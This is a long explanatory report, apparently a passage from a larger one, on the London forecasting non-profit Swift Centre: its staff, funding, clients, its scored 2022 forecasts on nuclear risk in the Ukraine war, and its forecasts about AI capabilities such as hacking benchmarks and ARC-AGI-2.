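# The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting: how it works and what it has forecast about AI

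## What the Swift Centre is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is a small non-profit in London that makes probability forecasts for decision-makers. Michael Story, an experienced forecaster, founded it in 2022. Clients bring a concern, such as the risks to a business in an unstable region or the skills that the next AI systems may have. The Centre helps turn the concern into questions with definite answers, and its forecasters put a probability on each and explain it in writing. It also runs workshops that teach officials and company staff to do the same.

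The Swift Centre appears to be a company limited by guarantee, formed in March 2022. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to pay a small fixed sum towards its debts if it fails. Many British charities and non-profits take this form.

### Superforecasters and scores

Story and much of the Centre's vocabulary come from the Good Judgment Project. The project grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had run forecasting tournaments for over twenty years. Almost 300 experts made more than 28,000 predictions for him. Most of the experts did only slightly better than chance, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and those with the biggest media presence did worst. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held its own tournament, in which rival research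 teams put probabilities on world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. A small group of those volunteers consistently beat the rest, and the organisers called them superforecasters.

"Superforecaster" is now a trademark of the successor company, Good Judgment Inc., and people can still earn the title. Leonard Barrett, who has done some work for the Centre, took up forecasting during the pandemic while working in real estate. He came seventh of almost 7,000 people in a two-year contest on the coronavirus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Leonard Barrett*. He then became an accredited superforecaster.

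Forecasters judge one another first of all on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to a large number of events, about one in five of them should occur. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80% the arithmetic is:

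- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Good calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 20 days in every 100, someone who says "20%" each morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a neighbour says "80%" on 20 of the 100 mornings, and it rains on 16 of those days. On the other 80 mornings the neighbour says "5%", and it rains on four. The neighbour is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07, because the neighbour can tell wet days from dry ones.

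A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, such as the chance that a firm loses a contract if a war closes a shipping route. Decision makers can use their own options as the assumption and compare the results. The Centre has stressed rationales, which are forecasters' written reasons for their numbers, from the start. At its launch it promised forecasts from Good Judgment Project superforecasters and people from the financial industry, "collated and explained". The blog Astral Codex Ten quoted those words in July 2022, and the archive entry *Swift Centre For Applied Forecasting* preserves them.

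### Story and Newport

Story discussed his time in forecasting tournaments in *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, a late 2023 interview on the podcast Telling the Future, whose host also forecasts for the Centre. When fellow forecasters estimated the chance that Russia would do something aggressive, Story took their figure and raised it by 10%. He thought their analysis was sound but that they shared a bias on this point, and correcting for it was quicker than starting again. He said the method had stopped working because everyone by then expected Russia to be assertive.

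The idea for the Centre came from a complaint that Story made on Twitter in January 2022. He wrote that after years of forecasting and more than a thousand answered questions, it was surprisingly hard to find one forecast that had changed what someone did and helped them. In the interview he attributed this to the aims of the research, which had taught researchers how to find good forecasters, train them, arrange them in teams and combine their numbers. But decision makers, he said, seldom have a list of questions that need only probabilities. More often they have a vague unease about some country, and the most valuable forecast is a warning about a danger that nobody had thought to ask about. Story's remedy was to stay very close to decision makers and learn what options they have.

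Story also saw no point in producing forecasts that clients valued at less than they cost to produce. Some institutions had tried forecasting and then dropped it, and he concluded that they had not got their money's worth. He agreed with other forecasters that institutions instinctively dislike probabilities, but the ones that had tried forecasting cannot have been hostile to the idea.

The obvious alternative to a paid panel is a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as the probability. Story argued that this information only looks free, because people need some reward for betting. He pointed out that prediction markets are legal in Britain, but the unusual ones on the Betfair exchange attract very little money. He also said that companies with internal markets find that staff bet for fun and ignore the questions that matter to the business, such as whether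 a merger will go through. Story was selling the alternative, and prediction markets have grown enormously since. Monthly trading on each of the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, had reached tens of billions of dollars by the time a former top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* in 2026. But the forecaster complains that the bets go on basketball players and five-minute moves in the price of bitcoin, which is close to Story's point about what people choose to bet on.

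James Newport, the Centre's Executive Director, previously worked in government. He lists two posts at HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, on his forum profile, where he writes as JamesN. He was Head of Development Policy, and as a senior policy adviser he led on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine and on modelling and allocating the aid budget. He was also Head of Strategy at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and directed Impactful Government Careers. He has a master's degree in cognitive and decision sciences from University College London. His dissertation tested whether Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, could improve British officials' forecasts. He is also chief technology officer of Praxis, which makes an AI assessment platform for schools.

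Newport, who runs the Centre, was also Head of Policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and co-wrote its policy plan *A Narrow Path*. He co-founded Looking for Growth, a political movement for economic growth in the UK. He has therefore taken public positions in areas where the Centre forecasts and advises. Whoever leads a project helps choose its questions, but a panel supplies the numbers, so his positions are not evidence that any particular forecast is slanted.

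In an April 2026 essay, *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, Newport describes how he came to join the Centre. A couple of years before writing it, he had interested the Bank of England and the training team for the civil service's 50,000 policy officials in forecasting workshops. He could not raise the money to run them, or even to keep going for the six months that public procurement would take. A year later he joined the Centre to help deliver a grant for research into what stops officials from using forecasts, a question he thought he could already answer.

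### The money

The Centre's launch money was to come from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) listed $2 million for the launch, including salaries for a director and a team of expert forecasters. The team would forecast trends from the charts of Our World in Data, a site that publishes global statistics, and other topics relevant to humanity's long-term future.

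The award was a "regrant". The fund had given more than a hundred outside people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. It approved their proposals by default after checking for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. By mid-June 2022 these people had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Eleven of these, including the Centre's, were for $500,000 or more. A copy of the fund's public list, *ftx grants*, shows the same $2,000,000 for the Centre, and $300,000 for Good Judgment to forecast ten Our World in Data charts.

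Other mentions of the $2 million add little to the fund's own announcement. In July 2022 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on the Centre wrote that it "has received" the sum, but the page's references lead back to that announcement. The same month, Astral Codex Ten wrote only that it "looks like" the fund had spent $2 million. The distinction matters here because the announcement of an award is weaker evidence than a payment.

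FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. Some researchers never got the money they were expecting, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. The *FTX Examiner Report* says the bankruptcy estate pursued the largest donations first and collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The estate's deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024, according to a forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. None of these accounts mentions the Centre, and no public record found so far shows whether it received all, part or none of the $2 million, or whether it gave any back.

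*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post aimed at effective altruist donors, said that the Good Judgment Project and the Swift Centre had "received millions of dollars" for research and teaching. Newport called this a factual error, replying that the Centre "has not received millions in funding" and that most of its earnings had come from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. The post's author explained that the figure came from adding up entries in the spreadsheets of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and promised a correction. The claim was still in the post in October 2026.

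Newport did not mention FTX in his reply or give any figures for income. His reply is consistent with the Future Fund's announcement if the fund paid only part of the award, or if the Centre returned some of it, but he did not say that either had happened. He is the only source for the claim that most of the Centre's earnings come from clients.

Open Philanthropy's money is easier to trace. It recommended $200,000 for a series of forecasting workshops for UK policymakers and a public report on what they covered, according to its undated *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops*. That is a tenth of the FTX award and far less than "millions". It may be the grant that Newport joined to deliver, although he does not name the funder. By his account, the Centre did that work with record engagement and "still had to fight for a continuation" while tens of millions went to research and forecasting platforms.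 According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, the institute, which studies forecasting methods, won $10,080,000 over three years in February 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That is about fifty times the workshop grant, which supports his account of the difference in scale.

The shortage of grant money may also explain a change in how the Centre works. The 2022 plan was to have a salaried team of forecasters. The Centre now offers clients its "expert network", and at least one of its forecasters has said that their main job is something else.

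### Clients

Newport himself names the Centre's most prominent clients. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* he writes that he has led numerous workshops and small projects with teams from the Cabinet Office (which coordinates the British government's work), HM Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (which the government split up in 2026). He also lists GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He names one of these, Google DeepMind, in his forum profile. In his reply about funding he also said that the Centre was advising a minister's team on a central piece of its policy, and that he was about to go on secondment to advise one of the country's most influential decision-making committees. He did not name the minister or the committee.

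Newport describes the work as "small projects", which is a reason not to overstate it. It may have been as limited as a workshop for one team, or a department may have come to rely on the forecasts. No department's own account of the work has turned up to show which is closer to the truth.

A second account of the Google DeepMind work, also from the Centre, appears in its *Client Case Studies*. According to it, the company had built a set of tests of AI capabilities and asked how future systems might perform on them, and whether those capabilities would make AI a more prominent global issue. Forecasters with AI experience answered on a platform where the company could read their analysis and question them as they worked. The company included the final forecasts in a paper it published.

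Two other clients appear only in the case studies and accompanying testimonials. Metrea, an aerospace company, had a team monitoring risks in a volatile region. The Centre's forecasters joined that team for an online and in-person workshop, then wrote a risk report. Christian Holland of Metrea says the project dealt with risks to one of the firm's biggest sources of revenue, and calls the process excellent training in calibration. The Centre also ran a forecasting session for the Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk, at a conference of technical experts. It taught the experts some principles, gave them calibration exercises and then collected their estimates. Sarah Laderman of the network praises how quickly the facilitators absorbed complex material. The Centre says the estimates informed the response to risk over several years, a larger claim than any in Laderman's testimonial.

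Testimonials are advertising, so organisations publish only favourable ones. They do put a named person at the client on record, which the public evidence for the government work does not.

### Whether to work for AI laboratories

In the same 2026 discussion, one reader objected to Newport's remark that the Centre had helped frontier labs with their decisions. The reader thought such work probably did more harm than good, but admitted not having enough information to know. Newport said he could not give specifics. He suggested that the answer depended on whether one thinks it harmful to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, which implies that the Centre's work was of a similar kind. As further evidence of the Centre's intentions, he cited his time at ControlAI and the many AI safety projects that its forecasters had worked on "with and outside of the Swift Centre, including AI 2027". *AI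 2027* is a widely read scenario, published in 2025, in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. It is unclear from his wording whether the forecasters worked on it for the Centre or independently.

The critic weakly held the view that almost any work with the labs speeds up a dangerous race, and thought the opposing view was nearly as strong. Someone from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, part of which tests AI models, took the opposing view that companies need to know how dangerous their models are. They gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed was skilled at hacking. From the outside, that finding looked critical to Anthropic's decision to hold back a public release.

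The critic drew the opposite conclusion from the example. If Anthropic had released Mythos too early and hackers had used it against a bank or a government, the shock might have led legislators to intervene, which would have slowed the race far more than one delayed release. Companies had also backed away from their own safety commitments before, so a lab that knows of a danger may still carry on. The critic claimed to be only about 51% sure of all this.

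The argument for a useful disaster depends on the harm staying small and on governments drawing the intended lesson from it. The point about companies that know the risks and carry on is harder to answer. It applies directly to the Centre, because a lab can use a forecast of a dangerous capability to prepare safeguards or just to plan its next model. Newport has not made public what the labs asked or what they did with the answers, so it is unclear which of these happened.

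## How a forecast is made and scored: the nuclear war questions of 2022

Most of the Centre's work for clients is private, but in its first year it published several forecasts about the war in Ukraine, with the questions, the probabilities and many of the reasons. These forecasts are the best public record of how the Centre works, and enough time has passed to score them.

### The July outlook

In July 2022 the war was in its fifth month and Russia was slowly gaining ground in the south-east. Fifteen forecasters answered three questions for the Swift Centre's *Russian invasion of Ukraine*, and a version ran on 13 July in UnHerd (2022), a British comment site. For each question the Centre printed the median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order:

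- 12% that someone would use chemical or biological weapons in the war before 1 August 2023
- 21% that Russia and Ukraine would declare a full-scale ceasefire before 1 January 2023
- 8% that events involving Russian forces would kill 25 or more people on NATO territory before the end of 2023

Every question has a deadline and most have a threshold so that people can agree afterwards on what happened, but sometimes they still can't. One forecaster mentioned rumours that Russia had already used a small drone to drop chemical weapons in Mariupol. The rumours came from the Azov Battalion, a Ukrainian unit fighting in the city, and no outsider could check them. Even much clearer cases in Syria were still in dispute. The question was therefore less likely to resolve as "yes" than somebody was to use the weapons, and an army deciding whether to buy gas masks needs the probability of use.

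The Centre publishes its forecasters' reasons anonymously and includes some from both ends of the range. On chemical weapons, the forecasts ranged from 1% to 23%. Forecasters who thought an attack unlikely said that the weapons had little tactical value, that Russia had probably not used them even in the long siege of Mariupol, and that using them would strain China's support. Those with higher forecasts accepted much of this but doubted that Russia would act sensibly. One would not go below 15% because Russia had already made so many bad decisions. The Swift Centre's *Consequences of Russia cutting off the gas this winter* includes the same warning about Russian decision-making. Readers can see from these reasons, but not from the 12% figure alone, that the panel disagreed more about Vladimir Putin's judgement than about the usefulness of chemical weapons.

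Forecasters agreed more about a ceasefire, and none gave it more than a 30% chance. Ukrainian public opinion was against one, Ukraine had men and Western weapons, and Russian industry could supply a slow artillery war for years. But forecasters also thought that Putin might accept a deal that let him save face, and that six months was a long time.

The questions come partly from the panel. For a later report, the Centre asked its forecasters which events might matter, reviewed and refined their suggestions, and then collected probabilities. The Centre does not explain in any of these reports whether forecasters see one another's answers before settling on their own, although according to the UnHerd version, the fifteen met to discuss the questions. Discussion spreads useful facts, but it can also spread mistakes, and taking the median does not remove an error that everyone shares.

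### Nine per cent

By October 2022, Ukraine had retaken much of the ground it had lost that year, Russia had drafted hundreds of thousands of men, and Putin had talked about using nuclear weapons. *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* (Nelson and Montgomery, 2022) said that such estimates had "mushroomed". The Centre asked its panel whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. UnHerd (2022) reported on 17 October that the median answer was 9% and that individual answers ranged from about 5% to 20%.

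To convey how high that was, the Centre imagined the danger continuing at the same level. If the chance of a detonation in half a year is 9%, the chance of getting through the half-year safely is 91%. A decade has 20 half-years:

0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15

That leaves a 15% chance of a decade without a nuclear explosion. The Centre's own figure was "less than 20%", which is the result if the 9% covers seven months instead of six. At that rate, the chance of no detonation in the 75 years since the Second World War would be below one in a million. The forecasters were in effect saying that the autumn of 2022 was far more dangerous than a typical period since the war.

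A 9% chance spread evenly over seven months is about 1.3% a month (1 − 0.91^(1/7) ≈ 0.013). The Centre used this monthly figure as the baseline for its conditional questions.

### If a city falls

The conditional questions came in pairs. The Centre asked how likely Ukraine was to retake a given place by 1 April 2023, and then how likely a nuclear detonation would be in the 30 days after Ukraine retook it. Four pairs were about cities and two about whole regions (oblasts).

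| Place | Ukraine retakes it by 1 April 2023 | Detonation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
| Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% |
| Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| All of Kherson and Zaporizhia oblasts | 31% | 3.2% |
| All of Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts | 18% | 1.2% |

The forecast nuclear risk rises as Ukraine advances, then falls. Sievierodonetsk was just a few miles behind the front, and one forecaster thought the Russian military had already allowed for losing it. Chaplynka, on the border of Crimea, and Melitopol are both in the south. Losing either would hurt Russia badly but leave it with a position to save, and the forecast risk rises to about four times the baseline.

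Mariupol was deep behind the Russian lines. Forecasters reasoned that if Ukraine had got that far, the Russian front would already have collapsed, and a government willing to use a nuclear weapon would probably have used it earlier. The low figure for Mariupol excludes any detonation during the advance, so it does not show that Ukraine could safely march on the city.

The regional forecasts are consistent with this. Ukraine could not free all of Donetsk and Luhansk without retaking Mariupol, which is in Donetsk. Dividing the 18% chance of freeing both regions by the 21% chance of retaking Mariupol gives about 86%, so the panel thought that if Ukraine retook the city, Russia would very probably lose the rest of both regions too.

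The write-up is less consistent about Putin. The panel gave a 10.5% chance that he would leave office, with one forecaster at 38%. According to the article, forecasters felt his departure would make a detonation less likely. Yet they put the probability of a detonation in the month after he left at 2%, above the 1.3% baseline. They gave a 15% chance of a coup attempt, but could not agree whether one would raise or lower the nuclear risk.

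The 9% baseline is also a poor comparison because it already includes the futures in which Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk, which the panel thought more likely than not. To see what difference the city makes, a reader needs the risk if Ukraine retakes it and the risk if Ukraine does not, and the Centre gave only the first.

### If Russia used a weapon

Three weeks later, the Centre asked its forecasters the nuclear question again for *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*. Their aggregate forecast had fallen from 9% to about 4%. The shorter time remaining explains little of the drop, since three weeks without a nuclear strike, at a constant risk, would have lowered the forecast only to about 8%. The forecasters had changed their minds because Russia had shown it was committed to fighting with conventional weapons. One pointed to the new troops and the strikes on Ukraine's power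 stations, and asked whether Putin was acting like a man who had run out of other options. Several thought his subordinates might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons.

Those other options included blowing up the Kakhovka dam, which one forecaster thought could satisfy Russian hardliners without a nuclear bomb. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, had already warned of such an attack. In June 2023 an explosion destroyed the dam while Russian forces controlled it. This was perhaps the most useful warning in the report, but it appeared among the reasons without a probability, so it can't count towards the Centre's score.

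The panel also forecast 14 possible consequences of a detonation. This time the Centre usually asked for the probability of each consequence with and without a detonation, which solves the problem with the October baseline.

| Event within 90 days | After a detonation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A NATO country's forces enter Ukraine or its airspace to fight | 58% | 0.6% |
| A blockade of Kaliningrad, Russia's Baltic outpost | 44% | almost zero |
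| Putin leaves office | 44% | 4.2% |
| The US designates Russia a state sponsor of terrorism | 40% | 4% |
| An American nuclear strike on Russia | 11% | close to zero |
| A US–Russian nuclear war that kills at least a million | 5% | below 0.1% |

A war across the Taiwan Strait by 2027 was the only event the forecasters considered less likely after a detonation, with its probability falling from 26% to 21%. One forecaster thought that seeing nuclear war might frighten both America and China.

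The 58% is an aggregate of answers that ran from 1% to 90%, and the forecasters disagreed about almost everything that mattered to the question. A defence ministry that saw only the aggregate would wrongly think the panel was mildly confident that NATO forces would intervene. American, NATO and EU officials had suggested that they would respond with force, but forecasters recognised that these remarks might be meant only to deter Russia.

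An average can also mislead by combining very different outcomes. The panel expected American GDP in 2023 to be $23.5 trillion without a detonation and $21.3 trillion with one, nearly 10% less. One forecaster explained that their own figure combined a 10% chance of full nuclear war, in which case GDP would probably be zero, with a fall of about 4% otherwise. The result was a deep recession, which the forecaster did not expect in either case.

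Multiplying along the chain gives the overall risk of a large nuclear war that began this way. In this part of the report the Centre gives the chance of a first detonation more exactly, as 4.3%:

0.043 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

That is about a 0.2% chance, or one in 465, of an event that would kill at least a million people. Individual answers for the last step ran from 0.25% to 10%, so the same calculation gives anything from 0.01% to 0.4%.

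### Other forecasters that October

The Centre's 9% was close to the forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who publish joint estimates. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the next month and a 16% chance in the next year. Spread evenly, 16% a year is about 10% over seven months. But Samotsvety's members put much of the risk in the first month, which raises the seven-month figure to between 11% and 12%. That is slightly above the Centre's estimate, even though Samotsvety's question covered only Russian use in Ukraine.

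The Centre never asked about October, the first month, by itself. Its 1.3% for that month is the 9% divided up on the assumption that the risk was the same every month. Most of the much larger gap for October, 5.3% against 1.3%, may therefore not be real.

Samotsvety also published its seven members' answers, which ranged from 0.1% to 27% for the coming month. Their median was 7% and their mean about 8%, but the group's own method of combining them gave 5.3%. The choice of method can therefore change a result as much as a real difference of opinion between two panels. The group had already corrected an aggregation error in early October, and it warned that with so few members, each person's forecast could noticeably shift the result. One member was uneasy about the exercise because the usual technique of starting from base rates hardly applied. On 19 October, Samotsvety added a note that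 its estimates seemed a bit out of date and referred readers to the Centre's forecast.

A much larger crowd answered a broader question on INFER, a public forecasting platform that is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), 129 people arrived at 7.71% for a round that ran from 6 October to 6 November. A nuclear test would have counted as "yes" on INFER but not for the Centre or Samotsvety, so the INFER crowd may have been no more worried about an attack than those two groups were.

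### Scoring the war forecasts

Nobody detonated a nuclear weapon, so the 9% forecast has a Brier score of 0.008 (0.09²). That is a very good score, but it is weak evidence that 9% was the right estimate. Forecasts of 1% and 20% would have scored 0.0001 and 0.04. A winter without a detonation had a 99% chance of happening if the true risk was 1%, and a 91% chance if it was 9%. The outcome therefore fits the lower figure only about 1.09 times as well, which is little reason to prefer it.

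Later events give some reason to think the panel was too worried. Ukraine has crossed several of Russia's declared red lines without a nuclear response, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*. In June 2025, Ukraine even attacked Russia's strategic bombers with drones. But this is only one war, and the danger could have been real even though it didn't lead to disaster.

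The territorial forecasts are a better test, and the Centre did badly on them. On 1 April 2023 Russia still held all four cities. The scores are:

- Sievierodonetsk: 0.71² = 0.504
- Melitopol: 0.48² = 0.230
- Chaplynka: 0.44² = 0.194
- Mariupol: 0.21² = 0.044

The mean is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Neither pair of regions changed hands, and including those two forecasts lowers the mean to 0.18. The panel made its forecasts just after a run of Ukrainian victories and seems to have expected the run to continue.

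However, the four failures were linked, because a stalled Ukrainian advance would make all four forecasts miss. If the cities' fates had been independent, the panel's forecasts would imply a 7% chance that Ukraine would take none of them. If Ukraine could reach the others only after taking Sievierodonetsk, the chance would be 29%, and events given a 29% chance should happen fairly often. The result also depended on the choice of cities, since Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November 2022 but the Centre had not asked about it.

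The July forecast of a 21% chance of a ceasefire scored better, at 0.04, because no ceasefire came by the deadline. In January 2026, Newport (2026) still listed a ceasefire as an open question for the year ahead.

Nobody can score the forecasts of what would follow a Ukrainian victory or a nuclear strike, because neither happened. This seriously limits what the record can prove, since decision makers need conditional forecasts like these most. A human panel may also still have an advantage on such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. It also estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

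### The 2025 review

According to a second-hand account, the Centre's review of its 2025 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.115 on 13 public questions. We have not found the review itself or a list of the 13 questions with their probabilities.

Newport's account of the year contains no probabilities. Newport writes that the Centre correctly forecast that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war, that H5N1 bird flu would not become a devastating pandemic, and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. He adds that it noticed the growing risk of American involvement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press. Three of these four successes were forecasts that something would not happen. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes for four days that May, so whether the first forecast was correct depends on how the question defined "significant".

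He does not mention a miss, but the review reportedly includes one, on liquefied natural gas (LNG). Without the wording, it is impossible to say exactly what went wrong, but the year was easy to misjudge for anyone who expected gas demand to keep growing at its 2024 rate. LNG supply grew by more than 5% in the first nine months, according to the International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q4-2025* (2025). But growth in demand for gas of all kinds slowed markedly after a strong 2024, because industry was weak and prices were high in the first half of the year, according to the agency's *The unfolding LNG wave is expected to drive stronger gas demand growth*.

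Whether 0.115 is a good score depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the 13 events happened. Suppose only one did, and a lazy forecaster had said 10% to everything:

(0.9² + 12 × 0.1²) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.07

That beats the Centre's score without any research. If two of the events happened, the same lazy forecaster would score 0.13 and the Centre would do better. If three happened, the lazy forecaster would score 0.19 and the Centre's score would look very good.

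*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. Both scores are better than 0.115, but the comparison is inconclusive because the ForecastBench questions were different and may have been easier.

Thirteen questions is also a very small sample. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error still beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time over 50 questions. Luck would matter even more over 13. The Centre could easily resolve part of the doubt by publishing all 13 questions with the probabilities and outcomes, so that anyone could compare its score with the lazy forecaster's.

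## What the Centre has forecast about AI: capabilities, policy and risk

The Centre has published much less about AI than about the war in Ukraine. UnHerd's *Swift Centre Forecasters* page, which collects the panel's articles for the site, has pieces on nuclear weapons, monkeypox and the risk of war between India and Pakistan, but none on AI. Only one probability about what AI will be able to do has been found on the Centre's own site, in an April 2025 report on ransomware. Newport's list of questions for 2026 has arguments but almost no numbers. The Centre also gave five AI forecasts to entrants in a 2026 competition, but the dashboard with the probabilities has not been found.

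The same goes for any forecast by the Centre of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area) will arrive, or of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some of the Centre's forecasters worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, but nothing shows that the Centre endorses the scenario's dates.

### Ransomware and hacking skills

In the Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* (2025), the panel forecast how many attacks with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, British organisations would report to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, in the year to the end of August 2025. The central estimate was 341, with an 80% chance of a total between 276 and 431. The NCSC had received 297 reports in 2022–23 and 317 in 2023–24, so the panel expected another small rise.

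Forecasters thought AI was more likely than geopolitics to cause a jump. One cited Amazon's security chief, who said attacks of all kinds across the internet rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million during 2024. The security chief attributed the rise to generative AI, which can write code and phishing emails for people without the skills. But reports to the NCSC rose by only 7% in the year to August 2024, so a large rise in attempts does not necessarily mean a large rise in reported victims.

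To measure the effect of AI, the Centre used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 22.5% of them without human guidance. The panel gave a 39% chance that some model would reach 30% by the end of August 2025, with individual answers from 20% to 55%. Reaching 30% meant solving 12 exercises instead of nine, which one forecaster thought could happen by chance.

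The forecast would have been much higher if the Cybench team had updated its leaderboard more often. One forecaster was 95% sure that a capable enough model would exist by the deadline, but gave only 45% to the question as written, because the model's score might not be recorded. Anyone who read the 39% as the chance that AI would get better at hacking would therefore have been badly misled. Later evidence supports the 95% estimate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in 2025 models started completing cyber tasks that usually take ten or more years of experience.

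If a model did reach 30%, the panel expected 353 attacks, 12 more than its central estimate. As with the nuclear questions of 2022, the Centre left out the other half of the comparison, the number of attacks if no model reached 30%. Treating the central estimates as averages gives a rough figure for it:

0.39 × 353 + 0.61 × x = 341, so x ≈ 333

The implied difference is then about 20 attacks, or 6%. Forecasters expected a small difference because two-thirds of the year had already passed, so a model that reached 30% in late August would have no time to affect the total. The panel's reassuring view of AI therefore applied only to the next four months.

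The panel also gave a 13% chance that, before the end of August, ransomware would put some part of Britain's critical national infrastructure out of action for at least seven days. One forecaster counted four comparable attacks since 2017, or about one every two years, which gives roughly 17% for four months. Another counted six and got 22.8%. Others thought both figures were much too high because a week is a very long outage.

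It was uncertain what would count. In late April 2025, a ransomware attack forced the retailer Marks & Spencer to stop taking online orders for about six weeks. Food is one of the official infrastructure sectors, but the company's shops stayed open, and one forecaster had already complained that it was "completely unclear" how many organisations the government designates as critical. The Centre's page lists no outcomes for these questions, although the forecast period ended in August 2025.

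### The technology questions for 2026

In his UnHerd article of 6 January 2026, Newport listed five technology questions that the Centre considered underrated. Four were about AI, robots or the companies that build them. The fifth was whether a private company would get more energy out of a fusion experiment than it put in, which he included partly because data centres need so much power. He called the probability of that "low" but gave no numerical probability for any of the five. His comments on the other four are consistent with a probability of either 30% or 90%, so they can't be scored for accuracy.

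#### A score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver looks at a few examples of how one grid turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Newport gave the average human score as 60–65% and described 85% as the usual threshold for AGI-level performance on this test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) offers a $200,000 bonus for scores above 85%.

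When Newport wrote, the record was 54%, held by Poetiq, a six-person team whose software directs the reasoning of other companies' models. The more optimistic forecasters argued that if an add-on could double performance in a few months, the big companies could build the same techniques into their next models and gain the remaining 30 points within the year. Sceptics replied that Poetiq had made the easy gains and that the rest were a harder kind of problem.

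The "doubling" was weaker evidence than it looked. Newport compared the 54% with an earlier best of 24%, but according to ARC Prize (2025), 24% was the winning score in a competition, from an entry that cost only $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model without an add-on, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December 2025 at $2.20 per puzzle, so the add-on's lead was about 16 points.

The bullish forecasters seem to have been right all the same, and much of the improvement came from better underlying models. Poetiq reported 75% after switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no special training of the model, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That was not on the official test set, so the two Poetiq scores are not strictly comparable. Models without an add-on then closed the gap:

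- GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% in March 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, according to IntuitionLabs.
- GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on 23 April, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, which marks the result as self-reported.

Newport asked whether a system would "exceed" 85%, and the answer is probably yes. GPT-5.5 only equalled that score, but IntuitionLabs also lists two add-on systems, from Confluence Lab and Imbue, at 97.9% and 95.1%. These should count, because Newport had treated an add-on system as the record holder. However, IntuitionLabs does not specify whether they solved the public puzzles or the ones ARC Prize keeps private for its official results. A high score on the public puzzles is less impressive because models may have seen them in training.

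Newport thought a score of 85% would be powerful evidence of progress towards a general reasoning model. That is less clear when the score comes from an add-on system. The Decoder reported that after Poetiq announced its 75%, one observer pointed out that its approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other problems.

#### A Chinese open model in the lead

Newport asked whether a Chinese company would release an open model, which anyone can download and run, with a longer "time horizon" than the closed Western models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

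He argued that the possibility should be taken seriously because the gap was closing faster than analysts had expected. A free model at the top of the chart would undercut the American companies' business and show that US export controls on chips had failed. The only counterargument he gave was the common assumption that export controls and better talent would keep the Americans ahead.

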